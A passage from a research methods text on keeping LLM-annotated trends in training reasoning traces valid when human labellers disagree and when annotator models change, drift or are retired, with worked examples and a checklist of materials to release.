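All the corrections that use human labels treat those labels as correct, so they estimate the rate that the annotators would have reported if they had read every trace. Baumann and colleagues made this assumption safer by removing texts on which annotators disagreed, but in a training study, removing ambiguous traces would change the rate being measured.

Suppose one person counts only performed checks as verification, while another also counts stated ones. Performed checks appear in 20% of traces throughout training, and traces with only a stated check grow from 5% to 20%. If the team corrects the annotator with the first person's labels, the estimated verification rate stays at 20%, and with the second person's labels it rises from 25% to 40%. Both corrections work as intended, but neither interval accounts for the disagreement between the two people.

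Human mistakes also carry over into the corrected trend. If people overlook checks more often in garbled early traces than in clear late ones, the correction itself will create a false rise in checking. People may also copy the language model's mistakes. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form showed the language model's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls the human labels toward it. The measured error would then be too small, and so would any correction based on it.

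Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate a model's errors from ambiguity in the task. They give the model's instructions to two more people who had no part in creating the reference labels, and see how often those people depart from the reference. If $h$ is their error rate and $m$ is the model's, the share of all labels that they attribute to ambiguity is

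$$\frac{h}{h + m} \times m$$

If the people differ from the reference on 10% of traces and the model differs on 15%, the formula attributes 6 of those 15 points to ambiguity and 9 to the model. The extra human labels are useful, but the formula seems arbitrary, because it would still attribute half the errors to the model if the model differed from the reference exactly as often as the people did.

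A more direct approach is to have two or three people label the same sample at each checkpoint and correct the trend separately with each person's labels. If verification rises by 12 points using one person's labels and 2 using another's, with intervals of ±4, labelling more traces won't resolve the difference. The team needs to find out which passages the labellers read differently and decide which reading its claim is about.

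## Keeping labels reproducible when the annotator model changes

A correction based on human labels applies only to the annotator model that produced the machine labels. If a team switches annotators partway through a study, or the provider changes the model offered under the same name, the annotator's errors may change. Many of the studies above used commercial models that run only on the provider's servers, so researchers can't keep a copy.

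### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that the alias `gpt-4o` moved from the May 2024 snapshot to the August one about a month after the August snapshot came out. Someone had asked for the exact date, but nobody could point to a record of it.

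A paper that names only "GPT-4o" doesn't identify which snapshot assigned the labels. GPT-4o mini is simpler because OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* page lists only one dated snapshot.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in model names with the 4.6 generation. For older models, Anthropic typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. A labeling job that was using the alias when it moved could have used both versions.

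Even with a snapshot, only the model's weights are guaranteed to stay the same. Anthropic may still change the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. The company describes the effects on behavior as minor and occasional but gives no measurements. A stricter safety classifier could seriously affect some studies if it blocked traces about chemistry or hacking. Labels would then be missing, perhaps more often for checkpoints that discuss those subjects in detail.

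OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a "system fingerprint", a code in the response that changes when OpenAI changes its configuration. A team that saves this code with every label can check whether its label rates jumped when the code changed.

### Identical calls with different answers

The same prompt may produce different labels even at temperature zero, where the system always picks the most probable next token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the system picks, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

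OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) includes an example in which five requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo for a short news item about a journey to Mars produced four different texts. All five had temperature zero, the same fingerprint and the same seed (a number meant to make the random choices repeatable). Three of the four texts matched until the middle of the third sentence, where one continued with "NASA" and the other two with "scientists and engineers".

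Microsoft warns that responses generally vary more when the call allows a longer output, so an annotator that quotes passages may vary more than one that only answers yes or no. Newer models may also not support the original temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, so a team can't repeat a "temperature 0" protocol on them.

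Random variation between runs of the same annotator is usually a small problem for a trend. If 4% of labels flip when a team labels the same 500 traces twice, equally often in each direction, the measured rate will typically move by about 0.9 percentage points. There is no reason to expect it to move up at late checkpoints and down at early ones. Changing the annotator is more dangerous because it can push all the later labels in the same direction.

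### Which annotators researchers can still call

The retirement schedules of OpenAI and Anthropic give this picture for December 2026:

| Annotator | Some studies that used it | Availability through the provider's own API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Gandhi and colleagues | Until January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o | Zeng and colleagues; d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | August and November 2024 snapshots until January 14, 2027 |
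| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Li and colleagues; Taveekitworachai and colleagues | Until January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5 | Long and colleagues | Until December 11, 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Xue and colleagues | Retired February 19, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Zhou and colleagues; Ríos-García and colleagues | Retired November 30, 2026 |

The first GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, is missing from the second row because OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled its shutdown for October 23, 2026.

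Researchers may get little warning before a model is shut down. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and gave 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Peer review can take longer than these notice periods, so a team might lose its annotator before a reviewer asks for another run.

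Some models remain available for a while after their general retirement. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) scheduled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's removal from the company's data platform for April 28, more than two months after Anthropic retired the model. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement takes models away from researchers doing comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday, but a study can't depend on that.

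OpenAI recommends `gpt-6-luna` as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but there is no reason to expect the new model to reproduce the labels of all four.

### How much the annotator can matter

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of coding answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A similar change in an annotator could stop a program from reading its labels. The two versions were separate snapshots, so the study shows what can happen when a model alias switches to a new snapshot. It does not measure drift within a single snapshot.

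Different models can also disagree badly when given the same instructions. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small open models label whether a medical chatbot's answer advised managing symptoms at home, visiting a medical service, or seeking a test or specialist. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.118. Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B applied the first two labels to nearly every answer, which explains much of the disagreement. On the home-management label, the other two models, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed on 79% of answers, with a kappa of 0.48.

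Even those two annotators, OLMo and Qwen, could support opposite conclusions. The researchers compared answers to questions written with little detail and with a lot of detail. For one chatbot, OLMo's labels showed more advice to visit a medical service when the questions lacked detail, while Qwen's showed less. Both differences were statistically significant. A team using only one of these annotators would have had no sign that its finding depended on which one it chose.

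These texts were chatbot answers, not reasoning traces, and stronger annotators may agree much better. In Gao and colleagues' test, for example, three models reached a kappa of 0.76 on the main actions in agent traces. A team can't infer from one task's figure how far its own two annotators will differ. Liu, Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend using several annotators and publishing the agreement between them.

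### A six-point step

Suppose a team labels 20 checkpoints during a training run. The provider retires the annotator after the tenth, and the team uses a newer model for the rest. Before the switch, both models labeled the same 500 traces for verification:

| | New annotator says yes | New annotator says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old annotator says yes | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Old annotator says no | 50 | 300 | 350 |
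| Total | 180 | 320 | 500 |

The old annotator labels 30% of the traces as containing verification, and the new one labels 36%. If the policy never changes, the published curve will stay at 30% for ten checkpoints and then jump to 36% when the annotator changes. Fitting a straight line to this curve hides the jump and exaggerates the increase, because the line rises from about 29% to 37%.

The two annotators agree on 86% of the traces, with a kappa of 0.68, which many papers would report as good agreement. The 95% interval for the difference in their rates is about 2.8 to 9.2 points. It is much narrower because both annotators labeled the same traces. With a separate sample of 500 for each annotator, it would be about 0.2 to 11.8 points.

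Subtracting six points from all the later rates works only if the gap between the annotators is the same throughout the run. Suppose half of the 500 traces came from early checkpoints, where the gap was 2 points, and half from late ones, where it was 10. Subtracting the average of 6 would leave the late rates 4 points too high compared with the early ones.

It's safer to relabel the first ten checkpoints with the new annotator, so that one model labels every checkpoint in the run. The team can do this even after the old annotator is no longer available, as long as it kept the traces.

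### Labeling a run in one batch

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Save traces from every chosen checkpoint, and label them together after training ends. A team can still label some traces during training to monitor the run, but it should label them again for the published trend.
2. Use one snapshot, one prompt and one set of settings.
3. Put the traces from all the checkpoints in random order, and send each one in a separate call.
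4. Save the time, the fingerprint if there is one, and the complete output of each call.
5. Label a fixed "anchor set" of traces at the start and end of the job, and again whenever the model, prompt, settings or serving software changes.

Labeling traces in random order keeps a change in the annotator during the job from distorting the trend across checkpoints. Suppose labeling takes ten days, and an update after the fifth adds six points to the measured rate. If the team labels the checkpoints in order, only the rates for the later half of them rise by six points. If it shuffles the traces, about half of each checkpoint's traces are labeled after the update, so every rate rises by about three points and the trend stays about the same.

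The anchor set should include traces from early, middle and late checkpoints, since an update may affect only one style of writing. The team can label the set twice on the first day to measure how many labels flip without any known change. With a flip rate of 4%, results from an anchor set of 500 traces would usually vary by less than 1.8 points between runs. Results from a set of 100 could vary by nearly 4 points, so it might miss a real 3-point shift.

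Comparing only the total number of yes labels before and after an update can hide changes in individual labels. If 40 labels change from no to yes and another 40 from yes to no, the total stays the same although the annotator now marks different passages. The team should count the changes in each direction and read some of the affected passages.

Human labels on the anchor set would also show whether a new annotator is more accurate than the old one. If a later policy uses a tool that doesn't appear in the anchor traces, the team can add new traces but should report results on the original set separately, so they stay comparable over time.

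### Open and closed annotators

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can archive the model and run it again years later. Fang and colleagues point out that proprietary models may change without notice, and that recording the version doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover it. They also warn that the computing environment can affect the labels that open-weight models produce. A team should therefore save the inference software and record the hardware and the numerical precision of the weights. If another company hosts the model, the team should find out whether that company serves the original weights or a compressed copy.

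Archiving an annotator model doesn't make its labels accurate. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to label public agent runs, and its labels agreed poorly with a person's. Another team could rerun the model on the same runs, but would probably get many of the same questionable labels.

If a closed model is more accurate, replacing it with an open one means more human labeling for the same precision. Suppose the closed model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, while the best open model has 0.80 and 0.75. With the correction described in the previous section, an estimate from the open model would need about 550 human labels per checkpoint to be as precise as one from the closed model with 400. At ten minutes a trace, the extra 150 labels would take 25 hours of reading per checkpoint.

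The gap between the open and closed annotators may be smaller for a simple label, so a team should test both on its own traces. If the open annotator is nearly as good and its errors are as steady across checkpoints, being able to rerun it seems worth a small loss of accuracy. If it is much worse, the team can use the closed model for the main result and run the open one on the same traces as a second measurement. If the two measurements disagree about whether the behavior rose, the finding depends on the annotator. If both show a similar rise, later researchers can at least repeat the open model's measurement.

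### What to release

| Material | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Traces, with the questions, checkpoints and tool outputs | Label them again with another annotator |
| The full prompt, including the codebook and examples | Give a new annotator the same instructions |
| Raw outputs, including invalid answers and retries | Check the quotes and apply a different counting rule |
| Model name, platform, settings, dates and fingerprints | Look for changes during the labeling |
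| Human labels and every set of anchor labels | Test a new annotator and correct its rates |

Reproducing labels depends most on having the traces. Researchers can no longer call Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Anthropic's API to repeat the labeling behind SimpleTIR's error-correction figures. With the traces, they could apply a newer annotator and check whether the difference from ReTool remains, which they can't do from the published percentages alone.

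The team should keep the prompt's text in a file it controls. An identifier for one of OpenAI's stored prompt objects isn't enough, because OpenAI has scheduled their shutdown for November 30, 2026. The team should also save failed calls and the passages that led to each label, since a file of final yes/no labels omits both.

Some traces contain private data, or benchmark answers that shouldn't end up in the training data of future models. In that case, a team could give other researchers access to the full set on request and publish a smaller, safe subset with all its labels. The subset should include traces from every checkpoint, so that others can test whether a new annotator finds the same change in behavior over training.
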